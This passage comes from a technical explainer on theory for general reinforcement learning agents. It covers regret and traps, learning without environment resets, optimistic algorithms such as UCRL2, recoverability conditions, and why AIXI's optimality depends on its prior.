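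An agent that cannot be reset could in principle benefit from such a rehearsal too, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) doubt that it would be enough. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, they argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that its training did not contain. It would then have to learn about them where its mistakes have real consequences.

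### Regret and traps

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. For a policy π in an environment μ over the first m steps, Leike defines it as

R(π, μ, m) = max{π′} E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π′, μ] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π, μ]

The first term is the highest expected total reward that any policy π′ could collect in μ, and the second is the expected total reward of π. Unlike value, regret does not discount later rewards. It also compares the agent with a policy that made the right choices from step 1, not with the best the agent could still do after its mistakes.

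Some regret is unavoidable because an agent needs time to learn how its environment works. The usual requirement is that regret be sublinear, meaning regret divided by m shrinks to zero as m grows. If regret grows like the square root of m, for example, the agent loses about 32 units in its first 1,000 steps, or 3.2% of the maximum, and 1,000 units in its first million, or 0.1%. If regret is linear, the agent keeps losing a fixed share of the available reward however long it runs. Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in every one of them.

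Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow at least linearly. A trap need not be unpleasant. An agent that could have earned 1 per step but has locked itself into earning 0.9 loses 100,000 units over a million steps, and it keeps losing 10% however long it runs. A single accident that loses 5,000 units is not a trap, because the loss becomes negligible over a long enough life. An irreversible change is not always a trap either. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which can't be undone but may well be what the drinker wanted.

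Ordinary exploration methods are dangerous near a trap. In one of Kosoy's examples, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Many algorithms explore by choosing an action at random on a small fraction of steps. Suppose an agent does this on 1% of its steps and otherwise takes action a. It has a 0.5% chance of taking b at each step, and about a 0.7% chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps.

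### Heaven and hell

This agent might have avoided the trap if it had stopped exploring. Hutter devised a simpler example, often called heaven and hell, in which no way of learning helps. It has two possible environments:

| First action | Reward in environment L | Reward in environment R |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 at every step | 0 at every step |
| Right | 0 at every step | 1 at every step |

Only the agent's first action makes any difference. An agent that knew whether it was in L or R would collect a total reward of m over m steps, but one that does not know has to choose before it has seen anything that could distinguish them. A faster computer or a better learning algorithm would not help, because there is no data to learn from. The agent can identify its environment from the first reward, but by then it is too late to use that information.

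Now suppose the agent lives for 100,000 steps and someone resets the environment every 1,000 steps. If the agent goes the wrong way in the first episode, it collects no reward for 1,000 steps. It goes the right way in the other 99 episodes and collects a reward of 99,000. Its regret is 1,000, or 1% of the total. Over 1,000 episodes the regret would still be 1,000, or 0.1% of the total, so regret is sublinear and the agent has learned. Without resets, an agent that makes the same mistake loses all 100,000.

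Kosoy explains that some researchers divide the agent's life into episodes without resetting the environment between them. In each episode, they compare the agent with the best policy that starts from the same situation. By this measure, an agent in hell loses 1,000 units in the first episode and none in later ones, because even the best policy would earn nothing once it started from hell.

| The agent goes the wrong way once | Reward collected | Regret |
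|---|---|---|
| Resets every 1,000 steps | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| One life, compared with the best policy from step 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| One life, compared afresh every 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,000 |

The last two rows describe the same life, so an agent can have low regret of the redefined kind and still have fallen into a trap. Kosoy reports that algorithms designed to achieve such low regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. An agent in a trap can also be asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it can still achieve. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap is finally acting optimally.

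Redefining regret is a reasonable way to judge whether an agent makes good use of its current situation, but a poor way to judge an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery. Kosoy gives both as examples of work where a fatal mistake during training is unacceptable.

### Why no agent can guarantee sublinear regret

An agent might try to hedge by choosing its first action at random. Suppose it goes right with probability p. In environment L it ends up in hell with probability p, so its expected regret over m steps is pm. In environment R it ends up in hell with probability 1 − p, so its expected regret is (1 − p)m. The two regrets add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. A fair coin gives an expected regret of 50,000 over 100,000 steps in each environment. Any other value of p lowers the expected regret in one environment and raises it by the same amount in the other.

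Prior beliefs do not remove the problem either. An agent that gives environment L a probability of 0.9 will go left and expect a regret of 10,000 over 100,000 steps. That is the best choice given its beliefs, but its actual regret will be either 0 or 100,000. AIXI has the same problem, because weighting environments by simplicity may lead it to favour one over the other but cannot make it perform well in both.

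Caution fails too, even if the agent has a safe option. Plaut and colleagues point out that an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk it. For example, a machine might give a reward of 0.5 per step until the agent pulls a lever, and from then on give 1 per step in one environment or 0 in another. The rewards before the pull are the same in both environments, so the agent cannot find out which one it is in by waiting.

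| Over 100,000 steps | Regret if the lever is good | Regret if the lever is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Pull at once | 0 | 50,000 |
| Pull after 50,000 steps | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Never pull | 50,000 | 0 |

The two regrets add up to half of m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is a quarter of m or more. An agent that refuses to explore never ends up worse off than it began, but it can still miss half of the reward it might have had.

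A very short program could simulate either environment L or environment R, so both belong to the class of all computable environments. No agent can therefore have sublinear regret in every environment in that class. In Leike's terms, the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) likewise concludes that, for Markov decision processes, any algorithm that guarantees sublinear regret over an unlimited time has to assume that the environment's states are connected in some way.

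This result means that no method of learning can guarantee success in every environment, so an agent's success would depend partly on facts about the world or on prior knowledge. The result does not show that an agent will do badly in our world, where dangers often come with warnings and where the agent may know something before it starts.

Hutter instead took the example to show that it is unfair to blame an agent heavily for a single wrong decision when it had too little information to get it right. He suggested counting the wrong first step as one error instead of m lost rewards, and asking whether errors become rare. This may be a fairer way to judge the agent, but its owner still loses all the reward.

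### Having no resets is different from being unable to recover

The impossibility proof depends on traps. Heaven and hell would be an easy problem, even without resets, if the agent could walk back from hell to the first choice. An agent that is never reset can therefore still recover from mistakes in some environments. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a robot arm that has closed a door can open it again by itself, but one that has pushed an object out of its reach will need help. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* makes the connection between resets and traps precise by adding an action to an environment with traps. The action always returns the agent to the starting state, with a reward of 0 for that step. A reset therefore gives the agent a way out of any trap, which the original environment lacked.

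Learning without resets can be hard even where there are no traps. Sharma and colleagues trained a standard algorithm to control a simulated cheetah running on an endless plane, where longer episodes should in theory make no difference. As they lengthened the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000, performance fell drastically. They blamed the way the algorithm estimates future reward. Each estimate relies on the estimate for the next step, so errors can pass along a very long chain of estimates. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps largely solved the problem for the cheetah. It did not help a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish had to leave the target before it could practise reaching it again.

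The difference was greatest when a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole. With frequent resets, the standard algorithm scored a perfect 1. With resets at least 100,000 steps apart, none of the four methods that Sharma and colleagues tested scored above 0.02. These are failures of particular algorithms and do not prove that the tasks are impossible without resets.

Learning with few resets was even an advantage in one task, moving a mug around a table. When the researchers started the trained agents from unfamiliar positions, the agent that had learned with frequent resets performed 37% worse. Two agents that had learned with few resets performed only 2% and 14% worse, probably because they had faced a wider range of situations in training.

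An agent can sometimes make up for the lack of resets by its own actions. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that if every state can be reached from every other, an agent can bring about an approximate reset, such as by wandering at random for long enough. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, argue that it is enough for the agent to be able to regain a high level of reward, from whatever state it can, even if it cannot return to an earlier state.

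## When can an agent learn without resets?

An agent that cannot reset its environment can still learn if the environment lets it recover from its mistakes. Researchers have stated this condition in several ways. The stricter versions give precise guarantees for small, fully observable environments. The looser versions cover more of general reinforcement learning, but usually guarantee only that the agent will eventually perform well.

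### Three conditions on a finite process

The strictest condition is ergodicity, under which an agent eventually reaches every state whatever it does. A warehouse robot whose state is its location would meet this condition if conveyor belts carried it around at random however it drove. It does not meet the condition in an ordinary warehouse, where it can stand still forever. In an ergodic process the agent has to try different actions, but it does not have to seek out new states.

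A communicating process requires only that, for any two states, some policy gets the agent from the first to the second in a finite expected number of steps. The warehouse meets this condition if the robot can drive from any aisle to any other. The robot now has to seek out information, but it can always return from wherever it explores.

A weakly communicating process may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good, such as the crate in which the robot arrived. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that the environment alone determines which states these are, and that the agent eventually leaves them whatever policy it follows. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses the fact that the agent visits them only finitely often, so they don't affect its long-run average reward.

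All three conditions exclude traps. If the robot can fall down a stairwell and never get out, the warehouse is not even weakly communicating. The heaven-and-hell environment is not weakly communicating either, because the agent cannot move between heaven and hell.

### Learning by optimism

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can learn in any communicating process with finitely many states. The agent sees its current state and knows how many states and actions there are, but not what the actions do. Their algorithm, UCRL2, repeats four steps:

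1. For every action in every state, estimate the average reward and the probability of each next state from what has happened so far.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Every process that fits within the margins counts as plausible.
3. Pick the plausible process that offers the highest long-run average reward, and work out a nearly optimal policy for it.
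4. Follow that policy until the number of tries of some action in some state has doubled, then go back to step 1.

The environment never restarts between rounds. The agent changes its policy wherever it happens to be.

Suppose the robot knows that one aisle gives a reward of about 0.6 per step. It has visited another aisle only a few times and received 0.2 per step on average, but the margin of error is so wide that 0.9 is still plausible. UCRL2 sends the robot to the second aisle. If that aisle is better, the robot collects more reward. Otherwise, the extra visits narrow the margin of error until the highest plausible reward there falls below 0.6, and the robot returns to the first aisle.

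The price of such a disappointment depends on how long the trip back takes. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter of the process:

D = max{s, s′} min{π} E[ steps needed to get from s to s′ under π ]

The diameter D of an environment is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, using the quickest policy for the trip. If no reward exceeds 1, an agent in the wrong state loses at most about D in total reward, because it could travel to the better state in D steps or fewer on average and carry on from there.

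After T steps in a process with S states and A actions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret of UCRL2 ≤ 34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

Regret here is T times the best long-run average reward, minus the reward the agent collected. The bound grows only slightly faster than the square root of T, so regret is sublinear. Jaksch and colleagues also proved a limit on what any algorithm can achieve. If S and A are at least 10, and D and T are large enough, then for every algorithm there is a process of that size and diameter in which

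expected regret ≥ 0.015 × √(D × S × A × T)

The proof uses a process in which one action is slightly better than many others that look the same, and the agent moves only rarely between rewarded and unrewarded states. The agent therefore needs a long time to identify the better action.

Take a small process with 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, and let δ be 0.01. After a trillion steps, the upper bound on UCRL2's regret is about 122 billion, or 12% of the maximum possible reward, while the lower bound is only about 670,000. The upper bound is larger than the number of steps, and so gives no information, until about 13 billion steps, which would take about 400 years at one step per second. UCRL2 may do much better than its guarantee, and Jaksch and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound depends correctly on the number of states and the diameter. Even so, the guarantee is of little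 practical use to a robot that has to learn within a single working life.

The next table keeps everything fixed except the diameter.

| Diameter | Upper bound for UCRL2 after a trillion steps | Expected regret that no algorithm can avoid in the worst process |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 122 billion | 670,000 |
| 2,000 | more than a trillion | 6.7 million |
| 10 billion | more than a trillion | 15 billion |
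| Infinite | none | 500 billion |

The last entry comes from heaven and hell. The entry above it is 1.5% of all the steps, and the share is the same for any lifetime T if the diameter is T/(S × A), because the lower bound is then 0.015 × T. So for any lifetime, some communicating process has a large enough diameter to make the agent lose a fixed share of its reward. Such a process contains no trap in the strict sense, because the agent could always get back eventually, but for a robot that lasts ten years, a mistake that takes ten thousand years to undo is as bad as a trap.

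UCRL2 can also fail in environments without traps. One example is a weakly communicating process in which the robot can never re-enter the crate. UCRL2 optimistically assumes that the crate gives the maximum reward and that every action has a tiny chance of leading there, so it keeps trying to return and never settles on an optimal policy. Jaksch and colleagues describe two remedies. The algorithm can treat any move it has never observed as impossible and do some extra exploration, which loses a large fixed amount of reward, or the designer can give it a rough estimate in advance of how much better one state can be than another.

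### What recent work has relaxed

Research in 2025 and 2026 has sharpened these results. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) study how regret grows over time in a fixed process. The second paper presents an algorithm whose regret in every communicating process is K × log(T) plus smaller terms, where K depends on the process and no reasonable algorithm can improve on it. Between a million steps and a trillion, log(T) only doubles. This is consistent with the square-root lower bound, which applies to the hardest process for each T. However, the logarithmic result describes only the long run and doesn't limit early losses.

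*Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly and are closer to what practitioners use. Earlier guarantees for the general form of these methods assumed ergodicity. The new guarantee assumes only that every policy ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T, and the algorithm needs no simulator that can reset to a chosen state.

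The results in each of these papers require a condition that rules out traps. Heaven and hell has only three states, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in every finite process. Dropping the condition means giving the agent extra information or changing the standard of success.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, instead compared an agent with the best it could do from its current situation. Their agent has a finite list of candidate environments of any kind. It acts as if it were in the candidate where it could earn the most reward, and discards that candidate when its observations contradict it. If the candidates are deterministic, there can be no more contradictions than candidates. With ten such candidates and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent falls short of the optimal value by more than 1% of the maximum on at most about 4,600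 steps. But an agent that has already fallen into a trap can still meet this standard, as it can with the redefined regret described earlier, because it is compared only with what is still possible from inside the trap.

### Imitating a reset

UCRL2 needs to see the state. In a partly hidden environment, an agent comparing two policies cannot tell whether both started from the same situation. Even-Dar and colleagues solve this with a homing strategy, a way of acting that gradually reduces the effect of the agent's starting point. Wherever the agent was before, the strategy brings it to roughly the same probabilities of being in each state, though not to a particular state.

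The random wandering mentioned earlier becomes an approximate reset in every environment that meets the conditions below, provided the agent also pauses at random. Suppose every action moves the agent from one of two rooms to the other. After ten moves the agent is back where it started, so the starting room still matters. If it instead tosses a coin ten times and moves only on heads, the number of heads is equally likely to be odd or even, so the agent is equally likely to end up in either room. Repeating the walk makes the reset more accurate. If one run halves the influence of the starting point, ten runs reduce it to less than a thousandth.

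Their simplest algorithm works in phases. In phase t, the agent tries every policy that depends only on the last t observations. It runs each policy in bursts of t steps, with homing between bursts, and then runs the best one the same way for much longer. The agent never stops homing, but homing takes up less and less of its time. If halving the influence of the starting point takes 50 steps, a burst of 1,000 steps needs about 500 steps of homing, which is a third of the total. A burst of a million steps needs about 1,000, or 0.1%. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the best possible average with probability 1.

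The guarantee requires finitely many hidden states and some way of getting from any state to any other. If the environment splits into parts that the agent cannot move between, the agent can at best achieve the highest average reward available within one of them. Homing can also be extremely slow. Suppose a cellar door opens only after 20 correct presses in a row on a two-button lock, and any mistake means starting again. An agent that knows the code leaves in 20 steps, whereas one that presses at random needs about two million on average. The number of policies to try also grows doubly exponentially with t. A second algorithm by Even-Dar and colleagues avoids this by building a model, but its running time is still exponential in the time the best policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward.

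### Regaining reward instead of states

General reinforcement learning often has no useful list of states to return to. Ryabko and Hutter therefore state their condition in terms of reward alone. Imagine an expert who has acted optimally from the start and a latecomer who has taken k arbitrary actions, perhaps terrible ones, before finding out how the environment works. An environment is value-stable if the latecomer can catch up except for a loss that is small compared with k. For every tolerance ε and any history of k actions, the latecomer must have a policy for which

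P( expert's reward − latecomer's reward over the next n steps > d(k, ε) + n × ε ) ≤ φ(n, ε)

Here d is the allowed loss, and d(k, ε)/k must shrink to zero as k grows. The probability φ of a larger loss must fall quickly enough as n grows that its sum over all n is finite. φ must not depend on what happened during the first k steps.

Every communicating process with finitely many states is value-stable. Ryabko and Hutter call such processes ergodic, using the word more loosely than most. Some environments that cannot be described with finitely many states are also value-stable. In one example, the agent faces an endless row of slot machines and can move one machine up or return to the first. A latecomer who starts after k steps can catch up with a suitably patient expert in about √k steps, or 1,000 steps when k is one million.

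Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every one. An agent following this policy exploits its current hypothesis about the environment, but from time to time it tests another that predicts more reward, acting as if that one were true. If the predicted reward doesn't arrive, the agent eventually discards the hypothesis. The agent loses some reward in each failed test, but value stability keeps the loss small relative to the agent's age.

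Without this limit on the loss, learning can fail even though nothing is permanently lost. In another example, action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b always gives 0 in one environment. In others, b gives 0 until the agent has chosen it more times in a row than it has ever chosen a, and then gives 2. An agent that has chosen a 1,000 times must choose b more than 1,000 times in a row to find out which kind of environment it is in, and if b is worthless, its average reward falls to one half. If it chooses a more times before testing b again, the next test must be even longer. An agent that stops testing may miss the higher reward forever.

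### Recovery depends on discounting

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state a similar condition for agents that discount future reward. An environment ν satisfies recoverability if

max{π} | E[ V*(ν, h) | π*, ν ] − E[ V*(ν, h) | π, ν ] | → 0 as t → ∞

where h is the history when the agent reaches step t, V* is the optimal value from that history, and π* is the optimal policy for ν. In words, let the worst possible policy act until step t and then hand over to the optimal policy. Compare the value from that point with the value for an agent that was optimal all along. The difference must shrink to zero as the handover comes later.

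The condition does not require the agent to return to any particular state, and it allows for the best possible recovery. Leike and colleagues use it to prove that, given suitable discounting, agents that come to act optimally also have sublinear regret.

An agent can lose a smaller share of its value when recovering from a mistake as it gets older, because it looks further ahead. Suppose a mistake leaves the robot 100 steps away from a place that pays 1 per step, and it earns nothing on the way. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.99, the robot loses 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of its value on the trip at any age. Leike and colleagues also consider the discount function exp(−√t)/√t, under which the remaining weight at step t is about 2 × exp(−√t). The share lost on the same trip is then 1 − exp(√t − √(t + 100)), which falls toward zero as t grows.

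| Step at which the detour begins | Loss with discount factor 0.99 | Loss with discount exp(−√t)/√t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 100,000,000 | 63% | 0.5% |

Under the second discount function, the 1% effective horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step 1,000,000, so a delay of 100 steps matters less and less. Whenever the effective horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the states are partly hidden. Under geometric discounting, an ordinary warehouse may not be recoverable, because the condition would require the fixed distances in it to shrink.

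Recoverability therefore depends on both the environment and the agent's discounting. This makes it hard to rank as stronger or weaker than value stability, which does not depend on discounting. The warehouse is value-stable but not recoverable under geometric discounting. Conversely, suppose an environment tosses a coin at the start to decide whether every reward will be 0 or 1, whatever the agent does. It is recoverable because no action makes any difference, but it is not value-stable because it has no single long-run average reward.

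More patience does not help in a real trap. In heaven and hell, the difference in value is 1 at every age, under any discount function. An impatient agent may even enter a trap on purpose. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can have either a reward of 0.5 per step forever, or 1 per step for 100 steps and nothing afterwards. The second option has a value of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for the first, so the agent takes it even if it knows the outcome. Over 100,000 steps, it collects a total reward of 100 instead of 50,000. Leike and colleagues point out that, in general, even the optimal policy for a known environment can have linear regret without recoverability.

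### Does the real world meet these conditions?

The physical world is not ergodic, and Leike and colleagues say that the usual assumptions fail in "any but the simplest applications". Even the communicating condition is hard to defend for the world as a whole, because nobody can unburn fuel or return a city to its exact state from last year. Even if such returns were possible in principle, the diameter would be so large that the regret bound would be useless.

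Value stability and recoverability are more realistic because they require only that the agent can regain its earlier level of reward. A robot that breaks a mug can't restore it but can buy another, and a company that loses a customer can find a new one. Many ordinary mistakes are like this, and more become recoverable over a longer horizon. A burned forest, for example, may regrow in a century. But some losses are permanent, such as the extinction of a species or the agent's own destruction. Both conditions fail if even one such mistake permanently lowers the reward the agent can get.

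The conditions are most plausible for limited jobs in which people repair the damage the agent does. The textbook's recycling robot had such help, and a program that routes network traffic may have it too if engineers can undo its changes. These agents depend on people to recover, and an agent with more freedom or power could do damage that people cannot repair.

Real environments also change over time. Jaksch and colleagues allow for a limited number of changes by making UCRL2 discard what it has learned on a schedule, without resetting the environment. Regret then grows roughly like T^(2/3), which is still sublinear. But the diameter has to stay within the same limit after every change, so the environment must never develop a trap.

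An agent cannot confirm from its own experience that its environment is free of traps. As in the lever example, no number of harmless steps reveals what an untried action would do. The assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as the designer's knowledge or a mentor who can warn the agent. If the assurance is wrong, these algorithms are dangerous, because they explore as if they could recover from any mistake. UCRL2, for example, assumes the best about actions it has not tried, even if one of them is stepping off a cliff.

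## What does "optimal" mean, and is AIXI optimal?

An agent that has to learn about its environment cannot follow the optimal policy from the first step, and no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every computable environment. Theorists have therefore looked for another standard of optimality that an agent could meet without resetting its environment.

Hutter originally claimed that AIXI was "universally optimal". AIXI meets two of the proposed standards, Pareto optimality and Bayes optimality. However, every policy is Pareto optimal, and Bayes optimality depends on the agent's own prior. AIXI fails asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to end up acting optimally in every environment of the class.

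### Pareto optimality

A policy π is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. Formally, there must be no policy π′ for which

V(π′, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every environment ν in the class, and

V(π′, ν) > V(π, ν) for at least one of them,

where V is the value from the first step. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that Bayes-optimal policies always have this property, whatever the class.

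We learn little about AIXI from its Pareto optimality. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, a robot that starts work at once is not at least as good in every environment as one that never moves, because the class includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the robot stays still at the first step and 0 forever if it moves.

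The same construction shows that no policy Pareto dominates another. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, there is a history that both can produce and after which they act differently. We can then build an environment that replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's next action and 0 forever otherwise. A program for this environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. The environment also needs only finitely many hidden states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even in much smaller classes of environments.

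### Bayes optimality and the dogmatic prior

Bayes optimality uses the agent's beliefs to weigh gains in some environments against losses in others. A policy is Bayes optimal if, after every history h, it has the highest possible value V(π, ξ, h) in the Bayesian mixture ξ, and AIXI is defined as such a policy.

For a fixed prior, this is a demanding standard. But the prior can be almost anything that gives every candidate environment a positive weight. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy by giving high weight to environments that permanently punish any deviation from it.

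Leike's version of the construction starts with an ordinary prior and any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever". Each environment gets a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior puts a small share ε of the weight on the original environments and the rest on the copies. Suppose ε is 0.01, the left lever pays 0.02 per step, and the right lever, which the agent has never tried, would pay 1.

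| | Weight | Value of staying with the left lever | Value of trying the right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 0.01 | 0.02 | at most 1 |
| Copies that punish deviation | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.02 | at most 0.01 |

The agent keeps pulling the left lever and earns a fiftieth of what it could. Its experience never corrects the mistake, because the originals and the copies predict the same percepts as long as it obeys. A single pull of the right lever would refute the copies, but the agent considers that pull too dangerous. It will deviate only if it expects obedience to be worth no more than about 0.01.

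Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong dogmatic prior, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while random guessing would get half. An agent that considers only the next reward would avoid this problem, because later punishment wouldn't affect its choices.

They also constructed an indifference prior, for agents that care only about a fixed number of steps, m. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step. The first m bits of every program serve as a mask, and at each step where the mask has a 1, the program receives the opposite of the action the agent chose. All masks have equal weight, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every policy is therefore Bayes optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

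A further weakness of AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, is that it runs only programs it can prove never overstate their own value. Leike constructs a universal computer on which no such proof exists, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent. On this computer, AIXItl has no programs to choose from, however much time and memory it gets.

### What this does to the Legg–Hutter measure

A policy's Legg–Hutter score is its value in a weighted mixture of environments, so the score depends on the weights as well as the policy. AIXI has the highest possible score only if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any version of the measure, giving AIXI a suitable prior can bring its score arbitrarily close to the lowest any policy can get.

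One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. For example, the measure can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Other weights can bring a policy of doing nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

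The measure is therefore useful for comparing agents only after someone has justified a set of weights. Legg and Hutter's appeal to simplicity does not settle which weights to use, because the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

### Why a bad prior does less harm in prediction

Solomonoff's method of prediction also depends on the choice of universal computer, but for prediction the choice has only a limited effect. Suppose the method predicts a sequence of bits, and the shortest program that generates the sequence has K bits. Each time a prediction is wrong, the new bit rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so the method can make at most K errors, even if the sequence never ends.

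On another universal computer, the shortest program may be longer by at most the length of a compiler that translates between the two computers. This is called an invariance theorem. If the compiler is 1,000 bits long, the bound on the number of errors rises by at most 1,000.

No such theorem holds for AIXI. A computer that produces the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 can run any program written for the original computer with only 7 extra bits. Those 7 bits would add at most 7 errors to a predictor's error bound, but they can cause AIXI to follow a bad policy for life.

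A predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can detect every error. But an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get evidence against a false belief about an action it hasn't tried. A wrong action may also make every later reward unattainable, whereas a wrong prediction doesn't change the rest of the sequence.

Leike and Hutter consider the computers behind their bad priors unnatural. It would be reasonable to exclude such computers, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. One proposal is to require short compilers to and from some reference computer, but choosing the reference computer raises the same problem. The proposal also might not exclude every dogma, since a rule such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

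### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a standard that does not refer to a prior. It requires the agent to approach the best value still available to it in every environment of the class. Let h be the history when the agent reaches step t in environment μ. The agent's shortfall at that point is

Δₜ = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

where V* is the optimal value. Lattimore and Hutter proposed a strong and a weak form of the standard, and Leike adds a third, asymptotic optimality in mean. Each condition must hold for every μ in the class:

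- **Strong:** Δₜ → 0 with probability 1.
- **In mean:** E[Δₜ] → 0.
- **Weak:** (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1.

The strong form allows only finitely many large shortfalls. The form in mean allows them to keep happening as long as their probability shrinks to zero. The weak form allows them to keep happening as long as the fraction of time the agent spends on them shrinks to zero.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an environment that has two levers. One pays a coin with probability 2/3 at each pull, and the other with probability 1/3. The table shows which conditions different agents meet in this one environment. Each agent pulls the better lever except where stated, and the discount factor is constant, such as 0.9.

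| When the agent pulls the worse lever | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step t with probability 1/t | yes | yes | yes |
| Twice in a row, starting at step t with probability 1/t | no | yes | yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | no | no | yes |

The first agent keeps making mistakes, but its value before each choice reflects how unlikely a mistake is, so its shortfall vanishes. Once the second agent has pulled the worse lever, it is certain to pull it again. Its shortfall at that moment does not shrink with age, although such moments become rare. The third agent's mistakes are also certain, and they occur at fixed times, so averaging over possible histories does not make its shortfall vanish.

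All three forms compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent in a trap can satisfy them. In hell, V* and V are both 0, which makes the shortfall 0, and the agent satisfies even the strong condition in that environment.

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and say it seems unavoidable when an agent has to learn in an environment where some states are inescapable. Comparing the agent with the best policy from step 1 would bring back the problem of regret, and no agent could meet that standard.

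Asymptotic optimality also does not depend on what an agent does in any finite stretch of time. An agent that did nothing for its first billion steps could still meet the standard. Leike points out that this is in tension with discounting, which gives the near future the most weight. A precise limit on how long learning takes would be better, but he thinks no such limit is possible without further assumptions about the environment. He still concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only standard proposed for the general problem that some but not all agents can meet and that does not depend on a prior.

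### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal in the weak sense. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a numerical example of how this can happen.

Their agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action either gives 0 forever or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step onward. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probabilities of the starting steps begin with 1/4 and 1/12, and all of them together add up to 1/2.

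Always choosing the safe action has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 0 and then keeps whichever action is better. With probability 1/4 the risky action pays immediately, and the agent's value is 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action, which gives a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

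This is more than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later starting steps had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never". After updating, they have a probability of 1/103, and "never" has 102/103. Even if another try would succeed under every remaining starting step, its value would be at most

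(1/103) × 1 + (102/103) × 0.45 = 46.9/103, or about 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe action from then on. Waiting does not help, because the chance that the risky action ever yields reward remains 1/103. If it starts yielding reward at step 200, the agent will receive 0.5 per step forever when it could receive 1.

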